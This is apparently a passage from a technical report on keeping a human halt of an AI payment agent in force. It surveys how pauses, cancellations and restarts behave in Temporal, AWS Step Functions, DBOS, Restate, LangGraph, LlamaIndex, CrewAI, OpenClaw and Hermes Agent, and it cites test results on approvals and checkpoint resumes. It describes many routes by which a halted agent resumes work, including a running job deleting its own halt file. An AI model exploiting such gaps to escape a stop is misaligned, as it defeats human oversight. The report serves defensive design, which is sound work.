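If the payment agent delegates each supplier to a child workflow, pausing the parent doesn't stop the children from making payments, and someone has to pause each child separately. According to Temporal's command-line reference, cancel and terminate can act on every run that matches a query, but pause takes one workflow ID at a time. A script could list the runs and pause them in turn, though some would keep working until the script reached them.

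The command also doesn't pause schedules. A paused run still counts as active, so a schedule that forbids overlapping runs will not start another, but one that allows them will start a new, unpaused run at midnight. In Hatchet, another workflow system, a pause does nearly the opposite. It keeps new runs from starting but lets those in progress continue, according to Hatchet's *Pausing Workflows*. An operator who knows one system could easily stop the wrong runs in the other, and a halt on all supplier payments has to stop both new runs and those in progress.

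A paused run can time out during a long investigation. For example, a run with a 24-hour limit that someone pauses on Friday will time out before Monday. Investigators also can't query the paused run to find out which invoices it has paid, so they have to read its history.

### Canceling and terminating

A cancel request is meant to let a run finish in an orderly way. The server records the request and schedules a workflow task, and the code can then run cleanup logic. That cleanup may have effects, such as emailing suppliers or reversing a payment, so even a successful cancellation is weaker than a halt.

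Canceling a paused run is riskier. Suppose the accountant pauses the run, decides that it should never continue, and cancels it. The cancellation takes effect only when someone unpauses the run. Pending activity retries can also proceed then, and Temporal does not specify which comes first, so invoice 15 might go out before the code handles the cancellation.

Terminating the run avoids this. It works during a pause, and the workflow's code gets no chance to respond. An activity already in progress may still finish, because it runs in a worker's process, not in the server.

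But ending one run doesn't prevent another from starting. Temporal's command-line tool has a `signal-with-start` command, which sends a message to a workflow, starting the workflow first if it isn't running. If supplier emails reach the agent this way, the next email after a termination would start a new run, beginning with invoice 1. If the accountant had paused the run instead, the server would have stored the message.

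A pause has a similar gap. If someone starts a workflow under an ID that an open run already uses, the `TerminateExisting` policy ends the open run and starts a new one. A paused run is still open, so this policy would replace it with a run that isn't paused. Other policies make the server refuse the duplicate, but whoever starts the workflow chooses the policy and may not know about the halt.

### Whether a pause survives a reset

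When someone resets a run, Temporal terminates it and starts a new one with a copy of the history up to the chosen point. The new run continues from there with the current code, and its history lacks anything the old run did after that point. If the old run had paid invoices 13 and 14 and an engineer resets it to a point just after invoice 12, the new run will pay both again and then go on to 15, unless something stops it.

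Temporal confirms that an operator can reset a paused run but doesn't document whether the new run starts paused. There are two reasons to expect that the new run won't be paused.

The part of the history that a reset copies will normally end before the pause. Temporal's API reference lists the first and last workflow tasks among the available reset points. The server hands out no workflow tasks during a pause, so the last one will usually be older than the pause event.

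The second reason concerns events after the reset point, some of which the server can reapply. Temporal's *Enum ResetReapplyType* lets an operator reapply all eligible events, only signals, or none. Temporal's *Enum ResetReapplyExcludeType* lets the operator exclude signals, updates and events from Nexus, Temporal's system for calls between services. It also has an entry for cancel requests, marked as deprecated and unimplemented, but none for pauses.

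This isn't proof, because the server could carry over the paused status some other way. But a builder should assume a reset lifts the pause until a test on the installed version shows otherwise.

A pause written into the workflow's own code might survive a reset better than Temporal's pause command. Before that command existed, a reply in the forum thread *How to pause/unpause a temporal workflow?* suggested sending the run a signal that makes its code wait until another signal arrives. Since a reset can reapply signals, the 10:07 signal could reach the new run and make it wait again. This works only if the operator doesn't exclude signals from the reset and the code reaches the wait before it starts the next payment. The wait also doesn't stop retries of activities that the code has already scheduled.

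Pausing the new run before it does anything would help. Temporal's API lets a reset request include operations that the server applies before it generates the first new workflow task. However, the only such operation in the command-line reference changes which version of the code handles the run. If an operator resets first and pauses afterward, the next payment may go out before the pause takes effect.

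Engineers can also reset many runs at once. After a faulty release, for example, they use batch resets to return every affected run to the point before a particular build of the code handled it. If someone has paused some of those runs by hand, the batch reset could restart them. Temporal's run listings can filter by the status "Paused", so the engineer can find those runs first and leave them out.

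Long workflows may periodically close one run and continue in a new one with a fresh history. By default, a reset to a particular build can go back to an earlier run, whose history may end long before the halt. An option restricts the reset to the current run.

Pausing or resetting a parent workflow does not stop its child workflows. According to Temporal's release notes for version 1.27, a reset parent reconnects to a child that is still running and receives its result. A child that kept paying suppliers during the pause will therefore keep paying them through the reset.

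A halt record outside the history can cover the new run if it refers to something the reset preserves. Mistral AI's *Resetting Workflows* describes a similar reset in Mistral's own workflow product, where the new run keeps the same execution ID. Recording the halt against that ID is safer than recording it against the individual run. A halt epoch in the workflow's input also works, because the reset copies the old epoch number.

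### What unpausing releases

Unpausing a run resumes its code and releases the retries, messages and timers that built up during the pause. Suppose a payment for invoice 15 failed at 10:06 and was due for a retry at 10:08, but the accountant paused the run at 10:07. During the pause, a supplier sent a message at 10:40 and a timer for a payment summary fired at 11:00. When the accountant unpauses the run at 11:15, the retry can start and the code will process both the message and the timer.

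The retry is the most dangerous of these because it can start without a new decision by the agent. It repeats the earlier call, which may still contain the wrong bank details. Temporal states that if an operator paused an activity individually, an overdue retry starts immediately when the activity is unpaused. For a paused workflow, Temporal states only that pending retries can proceed after it is unpaused, so there is little reason to expect a delay.

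If an operator pauses both the workflow and the payment activity, the payment cannot proceed until someone unpauses both. The accountant's team could therefore list the pending activities with `temporal workflow describe` and pause the payment for invoice 15 before unpausing the workflow. The code could then handle the supplier's message while the payment waits. If that payment's details are wrong, it may be simpler to terminate the run and start a corrected one for the unpaid invoices.

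Unpausing a run briefly to let one message through is unsafe. Temporal warns that work can progress whenever the run is unpaused, and pausing again won't recall a payment that started in between.

### Restarting stopped work in other systems

Other durable-execution systems have commands that restart work a person stopped. The systems differ in whether recovery software uses those commands automatically and in how much of the stopped run the restart preserves.

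In Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, the restart command is *redrive*. According to AWS's *RedriveExecution*, it accepts executions of standard workflows that failed, timed out or were aborted within the last 14 days. An execution is marked "aborted" when someone stops it, so the same command restarts both halted and failed executions. Redrive continues from the unsuccessful step with the original input and workflow definition, so if either contained the wrong bank details, the restarted execution will use them again. In a workflow with parallel branches, redrive restarts every branch that failed or was aborted, including any the engineer wasn't thinking about.

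Redrive can be triggered without a person. AWS's Compute Blog shows how to set up a rule that detects a failed execution from an event and calls the redrive command. A field in the event reads "REDRIVABLE" when the execution is eligible. A rule that matched only this field could also restart executions that people had aborted, so the rule should also require the status "failed". AWS's *Restarting state machine executions with redrive in Step Functions* notes that each redrive adds an event to the history and increases a visible count, so the accountant can at least find out afterward that an execution was restarted.

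DBOS separates a human stop from a crash more clearly. According to DBOS's *Workflow Recovery*, an application on a single server recovers all PENDING workflows when it restarts. With Conductor, DBOS's management service, another server takes over the workflows of one that has died. Killing a process leaves its workflows PENDING, so recovery will start them again. DBOS's *Workflow Management* explains that canceling a workflow changes its status to CANCELLED and interrupts it at the start of its next step. Start-up recovery then skips it, which DBOS's *workflow commands* lists as one purpose of canceling.

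An operator can still resume a canceled DBOS workflow, which returns it to PENDING. The `fork_workflow` function copies a workflow up to a chosen step and gives the copy a new ID and the status PENDING. DBOS's *Why Your Workflows Should Be Postgres Rows* uses it in a script that finds every workflow that failed during a billing outage and restarts each from the billing step. A similar script with a broader search could restart canceled work if `fork_workflow` accepts canceled workflows, and a halt record that listed only the original ID would not cover the copy. The CANCELLED status is stored in the same database as the workflow's steps, so restoring a backup from before the halt would return the workflow to PENDING.

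Restate can cancel or pause an execution. Canceling sends the code an exception, which it can catch to undo earlier work, and leaves the execution in a final failed state. However, Restate can restart executions that succeeded or failed, so a canceled execution stays stopped only until someone restarts it. In one of Restate's examples, an engineer restarts an insurance claim after fixing a currency bug and keeps the approvals of three human reviewers, which saves them time. If one of them had halted the claim after approving it, the restarted run would still contain the approval.

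Restate can pause or resume all runs of a service at once. Suppose the accountant pauses a payment run in the afternoon. That evening an engineer pauses every run of the same service for database maintenance, and an hour later resumes all of them. The accountant's run starts again too, because its single "paused" status doesn't distinguish the accountant's halt from the engineer's. With separate halt records, the engineer lifts only the maintenance halt. The accountant's halt remains in H(t), so the run is not allowed to continue.

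Dapr is an open-source runtime for distributed applications. Its *How to* for version 1.16 lists commands to suspend, resume, terminate and rerun a workflow, but doesn't specify whether a terminated workflow can be rerun. Dapr keeps its workflow timers in a scheduler, and operators can export and import the scheduler's contents. If someone stops a sleeping workflow by deleting its timer, importing an older export could bring the timer back.

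Cloudflare's *Workflow instances now support pause(), resume(), restart(), and terminate() methods* describes similar controls and also doesn't specify whether a terminated instance can restart. These methods now work in local development, so a builder can test this without touching a live system. Programs can also call them, including `restart()`, which begins again at the first step and so could repeat all fourteen payments.

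| System | Stopped by | Command that starts the work again | Where the work continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Pause | `unpause` | Where it stopped |
| Temporal | Pause | `reset` | A chosen point, in a new run |
| AWS Step Functions | Abort | `RedriveExecution` | The unsuccessful step, under the same identifier |
| DBOS | Cancel | `resume` | After the last completed step |
| Restate | Pause | `resume` | Where it stopped |
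| Restate | Cancel | `restart-as-new` | The beginning, or a chosen journal entry |
| Dapr | Suspend | `resume` | Where it stopped |
| Dapr | Terminate | `rerun`, if it accepts terminated workflows | The beginning, or a chosen event |
| Cloudflare | Pause | `resume()` | Where it stopped |
| Cloudflare | Terminate | `restart()`, if it accepts terminated instances | The beginning |

A team can put its own tool in front of these commands, have it read the halt record, and remove direct access for everyone who doesn't need it. An engineer who tried to reset the accountant's run would then see who halted it and why. Automatic rules and scripts may still bypass the tool by calling the engine directly, so the check before each payment is still needed.

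That check must recognize restarted work even when its ID has changed. The workflow's input is a good place to store the original job's identifier, because a Temporal reset, an AWS redrive and a DBOS fork all preserve the input. A halt on the original job then also covers its copies.

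## Keeping a halt in force when an agent checkpoint is restored

Agent frameworks such as LangGraph and LlamaIndex Workflows mostly save snapshots instead of a full workflow history, so the plan in the snapshot determines what a restored run does next.

### The plan inside a snapshot

LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* explains what one of these snapshots contains. In LlamaIndex Workflows, the steps of a program send each other events, and each event starts the step that handles it. A snapshot holds the events that still need handling and the *state store*, where the developer keeps other values that must survive a restart. For the supplier payments, a simplified 10:00 snapshot would look like this:

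```
state store:     paid = invoices 1 to 12
pending events:  pay invoice 13
                 pay invoice 14
                 ...
                 pay invoice 40
```

On restore, the framework resends the pending events, and each one starts a payment without any new output from the model. A newer snapshot wouldn't help much either. One from 10:08, a minute after the halt, would list invoices 15 to 40 as pending and would record the halt only if the developer had added a field for it.

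After a restore, any step that was running when the program took the snapshot starts again from the beginning. LlamaIndex's example processes a hundred items, eight at a time, so a restore can repeat up to eight of them. LlamaIndex therefore warns that steps must be safe to repeat, but payments usually aren't.

A crash erases a halt flag set on the workflow object, such as `self.halted = True`, because snapshots leave out the object's attributes. A flag in the state store is lost if the run is restored from a snapshot taken before the halt. Another option is to check for a halt when the framework creates a *resource*, which is an object such as a payment client. The framework creates the resource by calling a function, and calls it again after a restart. That function could read the halt store and raise an error if a halt is in force, which should stop a restored run before its first payment.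 But the framework then reuses the resource without calling the function again, so this check would miss a halt issued later.

Deleting the snapshot is an unsafe way to halt the work. LlamaIndex's example script resumes from a snapshot file if one exists and otherwise starts a new run with the full list of items. If an engineer deleted the file to stop the payments, the next call of such a script would begin again at invoice 1.

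### How five frameworks resume

The frameworks disagree about what a resume should repeat. Khan tested five of them against the six properties that the paper requires of a correct resume:

- **Prefix continuation:** the run continues from the last saved point, with the state it had there.
- **Effect exactly-once:** no effect happens twice on the same branch of a run, however often the run stops and resumes.
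- **Fork determinism:** if people deliberately answer the same interrupt in different ways, each answer gets its own branch and its own outcome.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the framework refuses to save a state that breaks the program's own rules for what the state may contain.
- **Consume-once:** an interrupt accepts one answer, and stray copies of that answer cause no effects.
- **Recovery determinism:** two recoveries from the same saved record skip and repeat the same tasks.

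Khan also requires that runs eventually finish, because a framework that refused every resume would satisfy all six properties. But a run under a latched halt doesn't finish until someone lifts the halt. A team that turns these requirements into automated tests would therefore need to exempt halted runs, or a working halt would fail the tests.

Each test makes a fixed sequence of calls to a framework's saving and loading functions, with ordinary Python functions in place of the agent's steps and no language model. A counter records every effect, and some tests also record effects in a database outside the framework, because the framework's own state can look correct even when an effect has happened twice. Khan simulated most crashes by raising an exception, then repeated the important ones with SIGKILL, a signal that ends a process immediately. The tests sent the signal only after a particular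 write had reached the disk, so the results don't depend on chance timing.

| Framework and version | What was resumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A run waiting at an interrupt | Finished work did not repeat |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A crashed run | A finished task ran again, although its result was saved |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | An interrupt with a second, different answer | The first answer counted again |
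| LangGraph 1.2.9 | A run with an invalid value in its state | The framework had saved the value without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A crashed run, from a checkpoint | A finished method ran again, contrary to the documentation |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | A run saved with the `@persist` feature | Finished methods ran again; the documentation makes no promise |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | A run with separate steps for asking and answering | Passed every property tested |
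| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | A run waiting inside a step | The first part of the step ran again, as documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | A run that crashed inside a step | The framework could not load its own file |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | A saved agent state | No effects repeated, and the framework rejected altered state |

Khan killed one LangGraph test program after each of its five progress saves in turn. At all four points before the program had finished, the restored run repeated completed work, so the crash result does not depend on hitting one particular moment.

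A halt flag kept in CrewAI's saved state would probably disappear when a checkpoint is restored, even one saved after the halt. In the CrewAI checkpoint test, the first method added 1 to a counter in that state and the second added 10, but the program crashed in the second. After the restore both methods ran, and the external count showed that the first method's effect had happened twice. The counter still read 11, the correct total, but only because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values instead of loading the saved 1.

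pydantic-graph repeated nothing because nothing resumed. That stops payments, but by accident, and an engineer who finds a run that won't load may simply start a new one.

A framework can pass the tests and still lose a halt. Khan also tested DBOS, which passed on every property, but if someone halts a DBOS workflow by killing its process, recovery restarts the workflow. None of the tests halts a run and then tries to resume it, so they don't measure how often a halt gets lost.

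Khan worked alone and had not released the test code when the paper appeared, which makes the results harder to check, but several have outside support. Users had already reported the ignored second answer in LangGraph and the repeated method in CrewAI, and Khan reproduced both under controlled conditions.

### Changing a "yes" to a "no"

LangGraph can ignore a changed answer when a run returns to an earlier checkpoint, which matters most to someone trying to stop an agent. Khan paused a LangGraph run at an interrupt, answered `True`, then went back to the same checkpoint and answered `False`. LangGraph saved the second answer but never used it, and the new branch proceeded as if the answer were `True`. All five releases Khan tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, behaved this way.

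Khan repeated the test with two Claude models running the agent. A person approved a tool call, and the tool ran. The person then returned to the approval and changed the decision. In all 80 runs, the tool ran again with the old value. If the accountant approved invoice 15 and then rewound the run to answer "no", the agent would probably pay the invoice again.

Part of the difficulty is that the call carries too little information. Suppose LangGraph receives "yes" for an interrupt that was already answered "yes". The network may have delivered the first call twice, in which case nothing should happen. Or a person may want a second branch with the same answer, in which case the effect should happen again. If the calls are identical, the framework must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one wrong. Khan proves that choosing at random would still get one of the two cases wrong at least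 half the time. The call needs to include something that distinguishes a retry from a deliberate new branch.

The same argument applies to lifting a halt, though Khan doesn't say so. If replies contain only the run's identifier and the answer, a "yes" that approves a routine payment looks the same as a "yes" meant to lift the accountant's halt, and no framework could accept the first and refuse the second. Lifting a halt therefore needs its own command, or at least a field that identifies the halt to be lifted.

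### Several answers to one interrupt

One approval can also cause several effects. Khan left a LangGraph run waiting at an interrupt and had 2 to 16 processes answer it at nearly the same time. He tested 40 combinations of process count, arrival times and database, ten times each. The 400 approvals should have caused 400 effects but caused 2,628.

*Saturation*, Khan's term for the share of processes whose answer caused the effect, was 1.0 in 36 of the 40 combinations and never fell below 0.933. When 16 processes started together, a single approval caused 16 effects in every repetition, on both SQLite and PostgreSQL.

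This happens because LangGraph doesn't finish recording that an interrupt has been answered until the interrupted step ends, so the interrupt is still open to any answer that arrives while the step is running. Khan confirmed this by slowing the step down and having four processes arrive at different times. In the results below, 0.25 would mean that only one of the four processes caused the effect.

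| Step takes | Together | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no time | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 2 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A step that waits two seconds for a bank or a model therefore leaves the interrupt open for about two seconds.

When the processes gave different answers, LangGraph acted on each answer, but the saved state afterward contained only one. Suppose an approval service sends "yes" for invoice 15, and the accountant answers "no" while the payment step is running. The "no" would not stop the payment, and the saved state might contain only the "no".

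Khan's repair shows that a halt check can work in LangGraph if it happens when the checkpoint is loaded, before any step runs. The first version refused the extra answers when LangGraph tried to save them, after their effects had already happened. The second version refused them at loading by making each process claim the interrupt in the shared database, which allowed only one claim. One approval then caused one effect in all ten repetitions on each database, and also when the competing processes ran on two different machines.

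A builder could add a halt check at the same point by wrapping LangGraph's loading function to read the halt record and refuse to load a halted run. But LangGraph also calls this function when someone only wants to inspect a run. In Khan's tests, inspecting a waiting run used up its approval, so Khan added a setting that marks a call as inspection only. A halt check would need a similar setting, or investigators couldn't read the run they had halted. The gateway would still be needed to enforce halts issued after a run is loaded.

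### A waiting run is a weak halt

A team might try to halt an agent by leaving its approval request unanswered, since a run at an interrupt does nothing until it gets an answer. This kind of halt survives a crash. Khan killed waiting runs in the three frameworks that can wait this way, and the interrupt was still there after every restart.

But any call that supplies an answer ends it, so it isn't a latched halt. That call could come from a colleague clearing a list of approvals, a client retrying a request, or a script that resumes every waiting run, all without any reference to the accountant's decision.

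An interrupt may also fail to stop work running in parallel with it. *Stop Means Stop*, also by Khan, tested 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. While the workflows waited for approval, all 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the request went ahead, but none of the 331 scheduled for later steps in parallel branches did. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK also let parallel work go ahead while an approval was pending.

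How often this matters depends on how often a model requests several actions at once. On three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, four models running in LangGraph caused an effect while waiting for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, two models never combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup in 71 opportunities, but GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of 52. So an accountant who sees "waiting for approval" can't assume that the agent isn't paying something else.

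A halted run can still conveniently wait at an interrupt, provided that the halt record is stored elsewhere and the run checks it before continuing. LangGraph makes this fairly easy because on resume it reruns the interrupted step from its first line, so a halt check at the top of that step reads the current record each time. If the developer wraps the check in LangGraph's `@task`, however, a resume after an interrupt returns the saved result instead of checking the record again. Recording a halt check in a workflow history is the same mistake.

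A system can also authenticate the approvals and rejections it receives. *Stop Means Stop* describes SoundGate, a gateway that requires each decision to include a cryptographic code computed from a shared secret. In testing, it refused forged decisions. A system could require such a code to lift a halt, so that a resume script without the secret couldn't lift one. The code proves only that the sender had the secret, so someone who stole the secret could still lift a halt.

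### Stops typed into the conversation

Many people stop an agent by typing "stop" in the chat. Most frameworks save that message in the checkpoint as part of the conversation, so restoring the 10:00 checkpoint removes a "stop" typed at 10:07. Summarizing the conversation can also remove the message, as it removed the instruction to wait in Wang and colleagues' test.

A "stop" message may have no effect even if it survives the restore. In the LlamaIndex snapshot above, the pending events start the payment step directly. If that step calls the bank without consulting the model, nothing reads the conversation before invoice 15 is paid. A "stop" message is best treated as a request that software turns into a halt record as soon as it arrives. The agent can then check the record to confirm the halt, instead of just replying that it has stopped.

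*StateM* (Qin, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system that keeps this sort of control information outside the conversation. A file called a runbook lists the stages of a task, the permitted moves between them, the instructions for each stage, and the rules for recovery. The agent uses commands to check its current stage and request a move to another. The surrounding software checks the conditions it can test and can refuse the move. A person can also read and edit the runbook.

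Their reasons for this design also apply to halts. They hypothesize that a short plan loses its influence as commands and output pile up around it, and that an agent has trouble working out what is currently true from a long history of facts that held at different times. With StateM, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 83.1% for a reference result without it. On new business tasks, the average gain was about one percentage point. These scores measure how often agents finish their work, so they are weak evidence about whether agents would stay stopped.

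A runbook could include a stage called "halted" that only a person can end. After a restore, the agent would ask which stage it was in and learn that the run was halted, even if its conversation ended at 10:00. Three things could still go wrong:

- The agent can edit permitted parts of the runbook, so the halted stage would have to be outside those parts.
- Some agents save and restore project files, so a runbook kept among them would return to its 10:00 version.
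- StateM controls moves between stages, while the agent keeps its ordinary tools within each stage. An agent that didn't ask for its stage could go on paying.

The gateway therefore still has to enforce the halt.

### Forked copies

Software can load the same checkpoint more than once, and each load can start a separate run, or *fork*, with the same pending payments. Khan restored one LlamaIndex snapshot twice and answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and each copy ran to its own outcome. People fork runs for good reasons, such as trying a different approach from the same starting point. But as with a DBOS fork, a halt that applies only to the original run does not stop the copies.

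This could happen in SoundGate even though its halt record is well protected. SoundGate keeps a list of canceled runs and refuses any later effects from them. The list survived when Khan killed SoundGate and restarted it, because SoundGate can write each cancellation to disk before confirming it. But the list tracks runs only by their identifiers. When a second run in the tests used the same label for an effect as an earlier run, SoundGate allowed the effect. That is correct for unrelated runs, but if a canceled run were forked under a new identifier, the fork would also look unrelated, and SoundGate would presumably let it pay. Khan didn't test this case.

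The remedy is to halt the task or the lineage instead of a single run. A run's *lineage* is the chain of runs it descends from. Write A(r) for the set that contains run r and all its ancestors, and S for the set of runs that people have halted. The gateway allows an effect from r only if

A(r) ∩ S = ∅.

Suppose run A is the original payment run, an engineer forks run B from A's 10:00 checkpoint, and someone later forks run C from B. Run D is a new run that starts from the invoice list rather than from a checkpoint.

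| What the halt covers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A only | Stopped | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Run A and its descendants | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Continues |
| Run B and its descendants | Continues | Stopped | Stopped | Continues |
| The task "pay the March invoices" | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

If the bank details are wrong, the accountant needs to halt the task, because run D would use the same details. A halt on a lineage suits a problem that began in one copy, such as a bad instruction given only to B.

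The checkpoint can safely include a run's lineage. A halt may be newer than the checkpoint, but the ancestors the run had when the checkpoint was saved never change. When software forks a run, it adds the new run's identifier to the saved lineage. If it doesn't, the copy still carries its ancestors' identifiers, so a halt on any of them still covers it. However, nobody can halt that copy separately.

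The developer may have to save these identifiers explicitly. LangGraph finds checkpoints by a thread identifier and a checkpoint identifier. A fork within the same thread keeps the thread identifier, so a halt on the thread covers the fork, but it would not cover state copied into a new thread. In LlamaIndex Workflows, the task identifier and lineage belong in the state store, since the workflow object's attributes don't survive a restart.

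Using the task identifier as SoundGate's run identifier would make a cancellation cover every copy, but SoundGate would also refuse an action by one copy if another had already taken it. This would prevent two copies from paying the same invoice, but it would also block forks that are meant to repeat an action, such as sending two versions of a test message. Storing the halt's scope separately from the identifier used to detect duplicates avoids this conflict.

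Lifting a halt on the task would release all of its copies at once, and several of them may be about to pay the same invoices. Issuing the new halt epoch to only one copy avoids this. The gateway should also refuse calls without a task identifier, because a checkpoint saved before the team introduced these identifiers won't have one.

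## Keeping a halt in force through crashes and automatic restarts

When a server restarts, its software has to work out which unfinished runs a crash interrupted and which ones a person stopped on purpose.

### Why a stopped run looks like a crashed one

Suppose the server that runs the payment agent starts at 10:30 and finds one unfinished run. The run's saved status is "running", fourteen of its forty invoices are paid, and no process is working on it. A power cut could have left the run in this state, or an engineer could have killed the process at 10:07 because the accountant wanted the payments halted. The server should continue the run after a power cut but not after a deliberate halt, and it can distinguish the two only if the decision to halt was recorded.

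The way a process ended is poor evidence of why it ended. An engineer who runs `kill -9` sends the process SIGKILL, and Linux sends the same signal to a process when memory runs out. The agent platform OpenClaw has a watchdog that sends SIGKILL to OpenClaw's own server process if the main thread makes no progress for five minutes, so that a supervisor will start a new one. After an unexpected exit, OpenClaw searches systemd's records for the cause when it next starts, and lists the cause as unknown if it finds no evidence.

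Supervisors handle this ambiguity by providing their own stop command. The systemd service that Hermes Agent installs uses the setting `Restart=always`, according to Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*. Under that setting, systemd restarts the process whenever it exits, unless systemd itself stopped it, so a person has to use `systemctl stop` rather than `kill` to keep it down. But a service set to start at boot will still return when the machine reboots. A manual stop lasts longer under Docker's `unless-stopped` policy, which Nous Research uses in its example command for running Hermes in a container, because the container stays stopped even after Docker restarts.

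Trying to stop a process more forcefully can make it restart endlessly. Nous Research warns users not to add a systemd setting that runs `kill -9` after every stop, because the command also runs during ordinary restarts. It then kills the new process, systemd starts another, and the cycle repeats.

A supervisor's record covers only the process. If a colleague restarts the server for another reason, the saved runs inside it may continue, regardless of what the supervisor recorded.

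No widely reported incident appears to involve a restart reviving an agent that someone had halted. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because a restart that loses the halt can look like a successful recovery.

### What OpenClaw resumes

OpenClaw runs its agents inside one long-lived process. OpenClaw and Hermes both call this process a gateway, but this report calls it a server to avoid confusion with the gateway that checks tool calls against the halt record. Each conversation with an agent is a *session*.

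When someone shuts down the server in an orderly way, the late November 2026 version of OpenClaw saves a marker for each working session and then aborts the work. At the next start, each interrupted session gets one message, which begins "The Gateway restarted while you were working. Resume your work". The message also includes an instruction to check files, processes and outside actions before repeating anything. The payment agent may notice that it has already paid invoices 13 and 14. But it will probably go on to invoice 15, because the message gives a restart as the reason for the interruption and doesn't mention the accountant.

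A crash leaves no time to save markers, so OpenClaw also saves an identity for each run and clears it when the run ends. A separate ledger records when each server process started and whether it shut down properly. At start-up, OpenClaw resumes a run if its identity is still saved, no live process owns it, and it began under a server process that didn't shut down properly. It won't resume older orphaned runs, or any unmarked run if the ledger is missing. These conditions prevent long-forgotten work from restarting, but a run that an engineer stopped with `kill -9` meets all of them, so OpenClaw resumes it.

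An optional setting lets a supervisor stop the work permanently. The supervisor sets the environment variable `OPENCLAW_GATEWAY_RESTART_RESUME_SCOPE` to a token, which can be any text, and OpenClaw saves that token with every run and marker. At start-up, OpenClaw resumes only work whose saved token matches the current one. The table shows an orderly stop at 10:07 with and without a token.

| Time | Event | No token | Token A, then token B |
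|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The run starts | OpenClaw saves its identity | OpenClaw saves its identity and token A |
| 10:05 | A supplier's message arrives while the agent is busy | The message waits in a saved queue | The message waits in a saved queue |
| 10:07 | An engineer stops the server | OpenClaw saves a marker and aborts the run | OpenClaw saves a marker with token A and aborts the run |
| 10:30 | The server starts again | The agent is told to continue and reaches invoice 15 | OpenClaw clears the marker and the agent stays idle |
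| 10:30 | OpenClaw reaches the queue | The supplier's message runs after the resumed work | The message ends without running, and its sender is told that the server restarted first |

If the engineer had used `kill -9`, the process would have left no marker, but the last column would end the same way. OpenClaw saved token A when the run started, so it would still compare that token to token B and leave the run stopped.

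This is close to a halt epoch, since each run carries a value that no longer matches the required one. But the token covers the whole server, so starting under token B abandons the interrupted work of every agent on it. OpenClaw checks the token only when it recovers work, so if someone sends the agent a message at 10:35, a new run starts under token B and could pay invoice 15. The token also doesn't record who stopped the work or why, so the builder still needs a halt record.

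The variable also has to be set at the next start, or OpenClaw resumes interrupted work as usual. For example, if a deployment tool normally sets the variable but an engineer starts the server by hand from a terminal without it, the payments would continue. Keeping the variable in the service's own configuration makes this less likely.

A team that has never set a token can still use one in an emergency. Once the team sets one, OpenClaw treats work saved without a token as belonging to a different scope. Setting any token before the 10:30 start would therefore keep the payment run stopped, but it would also discard every other session's queued messages.

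OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation described no such control. It said recovery was always on, with nothing to configure, and its list of work that wouldn't resume didn't include work that had been deliberately stopped. A requested restart also waited up to five minutes for active work to finish, which might have been long enough for the agent to pay all 26 remaining invoices. The November version aborts the work promptly instead. The July version did close subagent runs interrupted more than two hours earlier instead of resuming them, which could have helped by accident.

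### Stopping one OpenClaw session

A user can also stop a single session while the server keeps running. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* states that explicit stops and cancellations "remain terminal" after a restart, so OpenClaw doesn't resume the stopped work. The September documentation gives the same rule for work a user cancels, but the July page didn't cover this case.

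When a run ends, OpenClaw clears its saved run identity, so the next start finds nothing to recover. The session's status alone wouldn't be enough to rule out recovery, because an orderly shutdown can also leave a session marked "killed", and OpenClaw resumes such a session if it has a shutdown marker.

However, the stop ends a run but leaves the conversation open. The transcript still contains the list of invoices, and a new message could lead the agent to continue with them. Archiving the session adds some protection because OpenClaw doesn't automatically resume archived sessions, but the same task could still start in another session.

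Some of OpenClaw's stop commands don't reach queued messages or *subagents*, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

| Command | Subagents | Queued messages |
|---|---|---|
| `/stop` typed in the chat | Canceled | Cleared |
| `sessions.abort` for the whole session | Cancellation requested | Cleared only with `clearQueued: true` |
| `sessions.abort` or `chat.abort` for one run | Those of that run are canceled | Other queued messages still run |
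| `chat.abort` without a run identifier | Keep running | Not specified |

If a developer builds a stop button that calls `chat.abort` without a run identifier, several subagents could keep making payments after someone presses it. A shell command that the agent deliberately started in the background also keeps running after a stop, even one made with `/stop`. If the agent had written a script to pay the invoices and launched it this way, someone would have to find and end that process separately.

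OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, and `/stop` shows how many subagents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. A stop button should show both numbers, because the accountant needs to know whether any subagent is still running.

### How Hermes Agent remembers a stop

Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, can run several *profiles* on one server, each an agent with its own bots, memory and scheduled jobs. Nous Research's *Running Many Gateways at Once* explains that stopping a profile "parks" it. The stop command writes a file called `gateway.parked` in the profile's folder, then sends the server a request to disconnect the profile's bots and skip its scheduled jobs. The file remains when the server restarts, and the profile stays offline until someone removes the file.

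This is a simple latched halt that covers all of a profile's future work on that server. It still has several gaps:

- Running `restart` on a parked profile normally removes the file and brings the profile back. An engineer who sees a silent bot and tries restarting it would lift the accountant's halt.
- Jobs that the scheduler has already started continue. If the payments began as a scheduled job at 10:00, parking the profile at 10:07 wouldn't stop them.
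- Hermes ignores the file's contents, so it doesn't need to contain a name or a reason.
- Nobody can park the default profile, and a profile that runs as its own separate process doesn't use the file.

Keeping the file in the profile's folder is another weakness. Hermes checks for the file every 30 seconds and may restart the profile if the file is gone. A payment job that was still running could delete it if the agent's tools can write to that folder, and restoring the folder from a backup made before 10:07 would also remove it.

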